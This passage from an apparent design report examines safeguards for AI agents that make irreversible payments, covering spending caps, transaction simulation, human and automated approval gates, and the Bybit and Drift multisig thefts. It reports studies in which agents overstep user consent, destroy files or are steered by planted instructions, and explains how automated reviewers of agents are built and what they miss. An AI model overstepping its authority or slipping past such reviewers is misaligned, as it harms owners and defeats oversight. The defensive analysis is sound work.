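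x402 works at the level of single payments. A seller answers a request with a price, and the agent's wallet signs an authorisation. For USDC, the signed fields listed by Circle are the payer, the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest valid times and a one-time number. An authorisation published by Avalanche as an example is valid for 65 seconds. In the "exact" scheme the buyer authorises the advertised price. In the "upto" scheme, as x402's *Payment Schemes* explains, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. A period cap should count that maximum until the final charge is known.

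None of these fields sets a budget. The user might not sign anything for a given payment, so the protection comes from whatever limits the wallet applies before it signs. Fireblocks warns that a funded account pays whatever the merchant quotes unless a policy rule forbids it.

Smart accounts on Ethereum are closer to AP2, because the user signs the limits and a contract can enforce them. Base describes a permission that specifies a token, the most that can be spent per period, the period's length, and a start and end time. Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, a draft standard, lets an application request such permissions from a wallet. It includes an expiry rule, and a request can let the wallet grant less than the application asked for.

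| System | What someone signs | What expires | What someone can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user signs an exact purchase, or conditions for a later one | The mandate, ideally after the shortest workable time | The agent's software should let the user manage active mandates; payment companies may invalidate payment tokens |
| x402 with USDC | The agent's wallet signs one transfer | The authorisation, often within minutes | The owner can withdraw the agent's access to the signing service, which stops later payments |
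| Ethereum spend permissions | The user signs an amount per period | The permission, at its end time | The account owner can cancel the permission on the blockchain |

The time it takes to revoke a permission counts toward T. Coinbase's *Revoke a spend permission* documents a request that cancels a permission by its identifier, but the cancellation is a blockchain operation, and the agent can keep spending until it takes effect. Short expiry times matter more with AP2, because the tool for managing mandates belongs to the shopping agent's software, which may be what went wrong.

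A user can also authorize a revocation in advance. MetaMask's *Use approval revocation permission* describes a signed permission that lets an application cancel the user's token approvals during an exploit, even if the user is asleep.

### Checking the exact transaction

Caps limit how much a bad payment can cost, but a bad payment below the cap still goes through. Two further checks examine the transaction itself just before it executes.

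In a simulation, software runs the exact transaction against a copy of the blockchain's current state and reports what would change. A person or another program then compares these changes with what the user intended. Comparing the predicted transfer with the requested tip would have exposed Lobstar Wilde's mistake. Some payment software already uses simulation. x402's *Exact* describes an optional check for Solana wallets that are themselves programs. The check simulates the payment, looks for a valid token transfer in the result, and accepts only wallet programs on a built-in list.

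An invariant is a condition that must hold regardless of intent, so software can enforce it without knowing the purpose of a transaction. The Phylax Credible Layer, which Elem and Talmon describe, lets protocol developers write such conditions in Solidity, the usual language for Ethereum contracts. For example, a single transaction must never make a healthy loan account open to forced sale. The sequencer, the computer that orders a network's transactions, simulates each transaction and drops any that would break a condition. Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, integrated the Credible Layer into its sequencer in January 2026.

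A badly written condition can block a legitimate payment, although Elem and Talmon write that the design produces no false positives by construction. Their claim is true in the narrow sense that the sequencer drops only transactions that break a written condition. The sequencer's operator also controls whether the checks run at all, so this design has the single-administrator problem too.

Neither method catches a mistaken intention. Someone still has to specify the correct outcome to compare with the simulated one, and if the agent does this, its answer may contain its own mistake. Lobstar Wilde had misread its balance, so a check against the number of tokens it meant to send would have passed. The expected amount should come from the user's request or a separate record.

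Invariants also cover only the states that somebody thought to forbid. The early adopters that Elem and Talmon list each deployed one to six conditions. The loan condition above applies to a single transaction, so as worded it would not catch an account pushed into danger over two transactions. A per-payment limit has the same weakness, because a payment can be split into smaller ones that each fall under the limit.

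The state can also change between simulation and execution. A trade that looked fair may execute after the price has moved, or the owner of a contract may have replaced its code. Such changes are much less likely to matter when a sequencer checks transactions as it orders them than when a wallet simulates them before sending. A wallet can reduce the risk by including the expected result in the transaction, such as the minimum it will accept in return, so that the trade fails if the result is worse.

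### When the agent has to move a large sum

A cap low enough to protect a company's money can still allow large payments if the company grants one-time exceptions. Suppose an agent pays suppliers under a cap of $2,000 a day but owes $80,000 in tax each quarter. Raising the daily cap to $80,000 would expose that amount every day for the sake of four payments a year. It makes more sense to leave the cap alone and grant a one-day permission for a single $80,000 payment to the tax authority's account. The worst outcome of the exception is then a mistaken payment to the tax authority, which the company has a fair chance of getting back.

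AP2's conditions allow this kind of permission. Its documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The amount is fairly large for an unattended purchase, but the agent can spend it only on those tickets. For large payments that nobody foresaw, Fireblocks lets a company require a person's approval above a threshold.

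Setting a cap is harder when the agent has to move a large sum quickly and nobody is available. An agent that guards a loan may need to add $50,000 of collateral within minutes when prices fall at night, and a cap that blocks the deposit could cause a loss. The designer can set a higher cap for one named function, such as deposits into the owner's loan account, and a low cap for everything else. The agent then cannot send the larger sum to a stranger, though the money is still at risk if the lending contract fails.

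Some agents' ordinary work would include making large, final payments to new recipients at any hour. The objection is right for these agents, because a cap low enough to protect the company would stop them from doing their job. The company then has to keep a reviewer on duty at all hours or accept that it could lose the full amount of a much higher cap.

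## Asking for approval: what human and automated reviewers catch

Keeping a reviewer on duty at all hours protects a company only if the reviewer notices wrong requests. Reviewers work at an approval gate, where an action waits until a person or a program allows it. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people at these gates notice wrong requests, and the results are mostly poor.

### One dangerous command per session

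Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can prompt its user to approve each command, or it can send the command to a second model for review, a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

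The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The automated reviewer alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped six. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

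If either reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, so adding the human raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The human testers caught six of the 116 commands that the model missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have caught 13.6% of those commands, or about 16, for a combined rate of 90.5%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the commands the model missed were probably harder for people to spot too.

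Who makes the final decision matters much more. If the model had only passed its objections to the testers, who could overrule them, and the testers had decided as they did in the study, each pair's combined review would have stopped just 137 commands in total, or 13.0%. A warning would presumably have made some testers check more carefully, but the study didn't try one.

Testers also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

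Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is a better product if it interrupts users less. The testers had no code or money of their own at stake, and someone about to send their employer's money might read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to see. The announcement also doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the model blocked in the same sessions. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people ordinarily click through prompts, but weak evidence about careful review of a few important decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

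A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found serious harm of this kind in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is consistent with the first comparison, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

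### Why reviewers stop looking

Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts for single commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The difference suggests that people engage much more with a decision when it comes once and covers the whole job than when it is one of dozens or hundreds in a day. The 97% doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most single commands are harmless, and a plan gives the user more to disagree with.

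A person overseeing a payments agent could approve the month's suppliers and amounts once, and software could check every transfer against that list. The check is necessary because the agent can depart from an approved plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

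Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Mitchell and her coauthors argue that agents make it nearly unavoidable, because users have to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces text faster than anyone can read it. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. The paper cites Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell's paper is a position paper, not an experiment, but its argument fits the decline from 17% to 5%.

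Some users respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 48% of active command-line users have written a standing rule that allows any shell command or has practically the same effect. Prompts may also give people too little information, as in 31 of the 290 reports of file damage that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed.

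Field data on code review shows a slower version of the same decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers over seven months as they completed 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

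The agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. The size of the changes stayed flat. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. That looks more like habit than a response to better code, but Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly and could not tell which it was.

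### How an automated reviewer decides

A model that reviews an agent's actions doesn't get tired, but it can be misled. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company tried to prevent this. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which could talk it into approving an action, or tool results, which may contain planted instructions. The judge in Magentic-UI, by contrast, reads the same history as the agent.

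The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check, tuned to block when in doubt, looks at every action that isn't on a list of safe ones. If it objects, the model reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

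In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. Similarly, a payment request like "settle up with the caterer" doesn't specify the amount or the account. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher miss rate for auto mode on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about scope or risk.

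Other tests used deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it against these attacks and 7% afterward. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so this test shows little about what the reviewer adds.

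A reviewer that reads only the text of a command can also miss what it will do in a particular project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command meant to remove old build files and recompile a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. The paper's system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the project with no network access. It then shows a reviewing model what changed, and keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

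To test this, the team built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a protected file, and paired each with a version whose tool really is harmless. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Each system ran each task only once, but repeated runs would be unlikely to close so wide a gap.

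The method works because a computer can restore a folder after the trial run. Since it can't undo a sent email or a completed transfer, Caper blocks the connection and reports only that the command tried to make one. For a blockchain transfer, a simulation of the exact transaction can replace the trial run. An instant bank payment usually can't be tested in a similar way, so the reviewer has to judge it from the request and the payment records.

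### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is a harmful mistake, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *d* the share of such mistakes that the reviewer catches. A review then saves *p* × *L* × *d* on average, and it pays if

*p* × *L* × *d* > cost of review and delay.

The burden of review includes the reviewer's time, whatever the company loses while the action waits, and the legitimate actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to questions that an agent asks about unclear instructions. The agent asks when the expected gain exceeds the burden on the user. In four kinds of task, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

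If an agent makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 payments and each mistake loses $50,000, the expected loss per payment is $50. At the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, a review saves the following amounts.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Saved per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Human after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | $2.50 |
| Human on average | 13.6% | $6.80 |
| Automated reviewer | 89% | $44.50 |
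| Human added to the automated reviewer | 0.6 points more | $0.28 |

If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour and delay costs nothing, the average human review is worth its cost only if it takes less than about seven minutes. Once an automated reviewer is in place, that limit falls to about 17 seconds. The catch rates behind these estimates come from coding commands, so a designer should replace them with figures from the company's own reviewers. Even as rough estimates, though, they are a reason not to add a person to every payment and count that as a second safeguard.

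The formula also overstates the value of asking often, because it treats each request separately. Every extra prompt lowers the reviewer's attention to later ones, so asking about a $20 payment leads to a worse review of a $50,000 payment that afternoon. It is better to send people only the requests where *p* × *L* is unusually large, such as a large first payment to a new account.

An automated reviewer can do much of that sorting. If it caught 89% of the mistakes and wrongly blocked 0.4% of correct payments, it would block about five of every 1,000 payments, few enough for a person to study properly. Roughly one of the five would be a real mistake. That person should not be able to release a blocked payment with a single click, because the high catch rate came from a reviewer whose refusals users could not simply override. In auto mode, a user who wants to send secrets outside the company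 has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

### Losses the owner could not survive

An average is a good guide for an owner who can absorb the bad outcomes. Suppose the agent in the example makes 1,000 payments a year and the automated reviewer misses 11% of its mistakes. The expected loss is now only $5.50 per payment, or $5,500 a year, which many businesses could bear. But the actual loss is zero in most years, and each year there is about a 10% chance that at least one $50,000 mistake gets through.

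If $50,000 is all the company has, it faces a one in ten chance of going bankrupt each year and a 42% chance over five years. The savings from the good years don't help, because a bankrupt company makes no more payments to spread the loss over. A better reviewer would make the loss less likely but wouldn't reduce its size.

The owner therefore also needs a hard limit. The designer first sets an exposure cap low enough that the company could survive the worst loss that could occur before anyone reacts, then uses the formula to decide which payments under the cap deserve a review. With a cap that holds the loss to $5,000, the same reviewer would still miss a mistake in about one year out of ten, but the company would survive it.

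### Approval screens that show consequences

How often a human reviewer catches a harmful action also depends on what the approval prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

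Their study had 80 participants, 20 for each of four screens. Each participant decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
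| The user's instruction and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information in the first place. The last screen added no facts, but combined them into one statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, this lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase), so combining the facts probably helps but may not. It made no difference to violations that depended on several linked steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

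The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half the requests were attacks. A reviewer who sees one bad payment in 1,000 will be less alert, so these rates would not carry over to ordinary work. The ranking of the screens is more likely to carry over.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind the last screen as an automatic gate with no human reviewer. It tracks which files came from which data and blocks an action if the result would break the user's instruction or if the record is incomplete. In 120 attacked runs, the number of harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

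### Rules that users write in advance

If people approve too much in the moment, they might do better by deciding beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant that proposed the same 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group was asked to approve every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

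The group with rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for those with a model's help. Its gap with the people who approved each action was statistically significant, at 20.1 points after adjustment, but its gap with those who had a model's help was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants had written "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Every request to read private information was unwanted, and a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything participants wanted, but only 10 of 35 chose one. They didn't know which requests would come, and keeping the choice open must have seemed prudent. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise,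 because it leaves the decision to be made later.

In the second group, the model asked the participants to decide on all seven unwanted actions, and they approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer can therefore detect every problem and still fail to prevent many of them if it leaves the decision to a person.

All of this happened in a simulation, without real money. Even so, for final actions, designers should steer users towards rules that settle the decision in advance, such as "never pay a new account more than $200", and keep "ask" for cases where the user will know more when the action comes up than when writing the rule.

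### Timing, and evidence before a destructive step

Most agents that work through many steps show the user only the finished result. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates when an earlier check would save time. If step *k* succeeds with probability *p*ₖ and the user has verified everything up to step *i*, the chance that the first error comes at step *m* is *p*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *p*ₘ₋₁ × (1 − *p*ₘ). For each possible error, the model multiplies this probability by the time needed to find the error and redo the work. It adds these results to the time spent checking and chooses the checkpoints with the lowest total.

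In a study with 48 participants, these checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task take 4.5% longer. The simulated agents were also very unreliable. Each step of an eight-step shopping task had a success rate of 87.5%, so the whole task would have succeeded only 34% of the time.

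In the model, a wrong step loses only time, because the agent can redo it. If the step is a bank transfer, the loss to measure is the money, and a check after the transfer is useless however efficient the schedule. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions as future work. For a final action, the checkpoint should come immediately before submission. An earlier one is useful mainly for catching a wrong plan before the agent builds on it.

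A gate can also require evidence instead of an opinion. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* tested a gate that held back destructive calls until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again. Across two models, it cut the share of runs with damaged work from 41.9% to 11.9%. A version that stepped in only when the agent already seemed to be accepting a false accusation or ignoring the evidence reached 10.8%.

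Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so a gate that blocked all changes would have scored perfectly. Nobody knows how often this gate would block a necessary deletion. The second confirmation is also weak if the person confirming also made the mistaken accusation. For payments, the evidence could be an invoice that matches a purchase order in a system the agent cannot edit.

### What a request for a final action must show

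Hossain and colleagues derive four principles for their screen: repeat the user's instruction word for word, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and let the reviewer check every claim. A request to approve a final action needs a few more items. Here is an agent's request to pay a freight company.

| What to show | Example | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | "Pay approved March invoices, up to $20,000 per supplier" | The stored message from the user |
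| The exact action | $18,400 in USDC to this full address, on Ethereum | The transaction waiting for a signature |
| The combined effect | Third payment to this supplier today; total $51,000; $9,000 left in the account | Payment records and a simulation |
| What is unusual | First payment to this address | Payment records |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Nobody can recall it after signing | The tool's reversibility class |
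| Evidence and gaps | The invoice matches an order; nobody has confirmed the new address | Links to both records |

The amount is below $20,000 and would look normal in an ordinary prompt, but the error is obvious when the amount appears next to the instruction and the day's total.

None of these entries should come from the agent's own summary. The approval should cover only the transaction on the screen, so that any later change to the amount, recipient or network sends it back to the reviewer. Attackers have falsified these screens, which is a reason to show the transaction on a second device. A designer might also make the reviewer type the amount instead of pressing a button. Mitchell and her coauthors recommend this kind of deliberate friction, though none of these studies tested it.

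### When nobody answers

A final action must wait until a reviewer explicitly approves it. Yan suggests letting an action go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels it, but only if the action is reversible. If final actions used the same countdown, any action proposed while the reviewer was asleep would go ahead without review.

An unanswered request should go to a second named person after a set time and then expire. The price, balance or invoice may change before someone replies, so a late "yes" should start a new request with current figures, not release the old transaction. While it waits, the agent can do work that it can undo. It should not keep sending the same request, since repetition wears reviewers down, and it should not look for another way to make the payment. Claude Code gives blocked agents a similar instruction, but the wallet or payment service has to enforce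 it. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or shuts the agent down if it is running where it can't ask anyone.

Waiting can also lose money, as with the loan that needs more collateral at night. For such cases, the owner has to grant a narrow permission in advance. Without that permission, the request should still expire, and the company takes the loss.

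## Requiring several approvers, and how they have been deceived

An approval gate with one reviewer fails if someone steals the reviewer's key, bribes the reviewer, or gets a false request past them when they are tired. For large final actions, the usual remedy is a multisig, an account that acts only when at least *k* of its *n* keyholders have signed. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the keyholders can all be wrong for the same reason.

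### How a multisig works

In a 3-of-5 account, five people each hold their own private key. One of them proposes a transaction, and the others see it in their wallet software and decide whether to sign. A smart contract carries out the transaction if at least three valid signatures match it, but it cannot check what the signers thought they were signing.

One stolen key, one dishonest employee or one careless click is therefore not enough to move the money. If two keys are lost, the other three people can still sign. A higher *k* makes theft harder but also makes it more likely that lost keys or absent colleagues will lock the owner out.

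Suppose an attacker sends a false request to all *n* signers and deceives each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of them sign is the sum, from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*, of

C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* people out of *n*. The middle column below uses *p* = 5%. The last column adds a 1% chance that everyone sees the same falsified screen and signs.

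| Account | Independent errors only | With a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% |

Each extra signature greatly reduces the risk if approvers have no shared cause of error. If a falsified screen can mislead them all, the risk barely falls beyond three signatures, and the screen accounts for about 90% of what remains. Halving the chance of a falsified screen would lower the 3-of-5 risk to 0.6%, which is better than requiring all five signatures would achieve.

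Adding approvers without raising *k*, the number of approvals required, makes an account easier to deceive because the attacker has more people to try. A 2-of-10 account fails 8.6% of the time even if the approvers' errors are independent.

The percentages are only examples. Two thefts give a better idea of how approvers fail in practice.

### Bybit: one altered web page

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large amount of ether in a wallet that required signatures from three of six signers. An outside company, Safe, provided the wallet software. On February 21, 2025, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own accounts. Thieves took about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

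According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers broke into Safe by tricking one of its developers earlier that month and stealing temporary login tokens, which let them into the company's cloud account without a second login check. Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* reports that they worked there from February 5 to 17, keeping to the developer's hours to avoid notice. On February 19 at 15:29:25 UTC, they apparently replaced a file behind the web page where customers review and sign transactions, according to the forensic report quoted in Richardson (2025), *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*.

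Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered page did. It worked normally until one of Bybit's signers approved a transaction from the targeted wallet. The page then sent the signer's device a different transaction that would replace the wallet's program code with code the attackers controlled. After three people had signed, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves and no longer needed anyone's signature. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that they emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes. According to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, the attackers removed the malicious code from Safe's page two minutes after the attack.

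On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) said that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. Five days later, Bybit released an interim report by the security firm Sygnia (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, 2025). Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe and had so far found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Because the attackers altered one page that every signer used, requiring all six signatures would probably have made the attack no harder. A higher threshold would have meant more work for them if they had broken into the devices one by one. A 3-of-6 account would fail only about 0.2% of the time if signers erred independently, each 5% of the time.

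The signers had a second display on their hardware wallets, the small devices that hold the keys. Rivas and colleagues infer that the web page showed the intended transfer while the wallets received the altered transaction. Some hardware wallets show the fields of such a request, and others ask for a signature on data the user can't read. Even on wallets that show the fields, the signs of trouble were a string of code and a one-digit field that had changed from 0 to 1. Bybit had also approved a similar-looking operation on January 14. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* correctly reports that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device, but those details would have been hard to verify from unreadable data.

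### Drift: two approvals that never expired

Drift is a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Any two members of its five-member Security Council could change the platform's rules, and changes took effect immediately. On April 1, 2026, thieves used approvals from two council members to make themselves administrator. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) puts the loss at $285.3 million, based on blockchain records. Drift later counted $295.7 million.

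The attackers relied on a Solana feature called a durable nonce. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within a minute or two if nobody submits it. A durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely, which helps people who sign on offline machines. Only whoever controls the nonce can cancel the transaction, so a signer who doesn't control it can't withdraw their signature.

The timeline below follows BlockSec, with the time of the pause from Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026).

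| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 23 | Durable nonce accounts linked to two council members appear, a sign that both had signed something |
| March 27 | Drift replaces the council after a change of member, which cancels the approvals collected so far |
| March 30 | A nonce account linked to a member of the new council appears; the attackers again have two approvals |
| April 1, about 16:05 | The attackers submit two stored transactions seconds apart and become administrator |
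| Minutes afterwards | They raise the withdrawal limits and make 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes |
| April 1, 18:31:47 | Drift pauses the platform |

The platform's code worked as its auditors had verified, but the attackers got the money out by having the platform accept their own worthless token as security for loans. Four Pillars, a research firm, found that a single transaction listed the token, gave it the maximum value as collateral and raised the withdrawal limits to around 500 trillion.

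Accounts differ on how the attackers got the signatures. BlockSec and Four Pillars say that signers were misled about what they were approving. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* says that the attackers obtained the approvals through compromised devices. In a preliminary statement in April, Drift said that people posing as a trading firm had met its contributors in person since the fall of 2025 and deposited over $1 million of their own money. It said that one contributor may have been compromised by a code repository the group shared, and that the group persuaded another to install a test app. Nexus Mutual also says that the March 27 change removed a delay on the council's decisions, whereas BlockSec says only that the delay was zero at the time of the attack. In April, investigators pointed to UNC4736 as the North Korean group responsible, but in June Drift (2026) reported that the forensic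 firm Mandiant attributed the theft to UNC6862.

The attackers in these cases could choose their targets, try again and keep each signature they got, so they were not limited to sending one false request to five people. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts on a whole council, each with an independent 5% chance of deceiving each signer. If approvals expire between attempts, the attacker has to deceive enough signers in the same attempt, whereas approvals that never expire can be collected one at a time.

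| Account | Approvals expire between attempts | Approvals never expire |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 20% | 67% |
| 3-of-5 | 1.2% | 32% |

On these assumptions, a 3-of-5 account with permanent approvals is weaker than a 2-of-5 account whose approvals expire. This is a reason to doubt Nexus Mutual's claim that a 3-of-5 threshold alone would have changed the outcome. The attackers would have had to deceive one more person, but they needed only three days to regain two approvals after Drift replaced the council.

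### Procedures, and which theft each would have stopped

| Procedure | Bybit | Drift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the request on an independent device | Would have shown new program code instead of a transfer | Would have shown a new administrator, if the signers saw the request at all | A second device per signer and several minutes per request |
| Compare hashes | Would have exposed the swap | Little help if the signers had the real transaction with a false description | A few minutes of tedious checking |
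| Let approvals expire | Little help, because the signers all signed for one routine transfer | Would have forced the attackers to deceive two people at nearly the same time | Signers have to be available together, and offline signing gets harder |
| Bind each approval to the exact action and current state | Would have helped only if the wallet accepted known code and nothing else | Cancelled the first set of approvals but not the second | Honest requests need new signatures whenever something changes |
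| Stop the proposer from approving | Little help, because one more signer would have used the same page | Would probably have required a third signer | One more person for every action |
| Give rule changes the strictest treatment | Would have blocked the new code or sent it to a stricter review | Would have done the same for the new administrator and the new limits | Slower repairs and upgrades |

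*Decoding* means turning the raw transaction into a plain statement of its effect, such as "replace this wallet's program". The device that does this must not rely on the page requesting the signature. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data, and any change to the data produces a completely different hash. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends running a verification script on a separate, secure workstation and comparing the hash it produces, byte by byte, with the one on the hardware wallet. Trail of Bits notes that it inferred some of Bybit's practices from outside the company.

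Matching hashes prove that the signer has the same transaction on both devices, but not that it should be approved. If the Drift signers received the true transaction labelled as routine maintenance, the hashes would have matched on every device, and only decoding the transaction would have helped. If malware made the signatures without the signers' knowledge, careful reading would not have helped, so the keys also need to be kept on a device that nobody uses for ordinary work. Drift announced that after its relaunch all signers would use dedicated devices and verify each transaction outside the main signing interface.

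Software can do some of the comparing. In Rivas and colleagues' reconstruction of the Bybit theft, the altered page restored the original transfer after each signature, so Safe's server stored a transfer with a signature that didn't match it. If the server had checked that they matched, it would have raised an alarm after the first signature, when the attackers still needed two more. The attackers might have found a way around such a check, but only by showing the later signers something more suspicious. Safe has since added this check.

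Both the proposal and the signatures approving it must expire. In the Drift theft, the first transaction recorded one council member's approval on the blockchain, and the second added the other approval and executed the change. If only the signatures expired, an attacker could record one approval before its deadline and then wait for another signer to make a mistake.

Short deadlines make signing harder for organisations that keep their keys offline. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Solana developers have proposed removing durable nonces, with deactivation planned for 2027. Exchanges and custodians would then have to redesign how they sign offline. A company can also refuse to sign anything without an expiry date, which doesn't require a change to the blockchain.

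The Stellar blockchain uses bound approvals. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest 9* explains that signers commit to a hash of the network, a one-time number, an expiry and the full tree of calls, so the coordinator who assembles the transaction can't alter any of these. But the coordinator also supplies other data along with the signatures, and the account's own code has to check that data.

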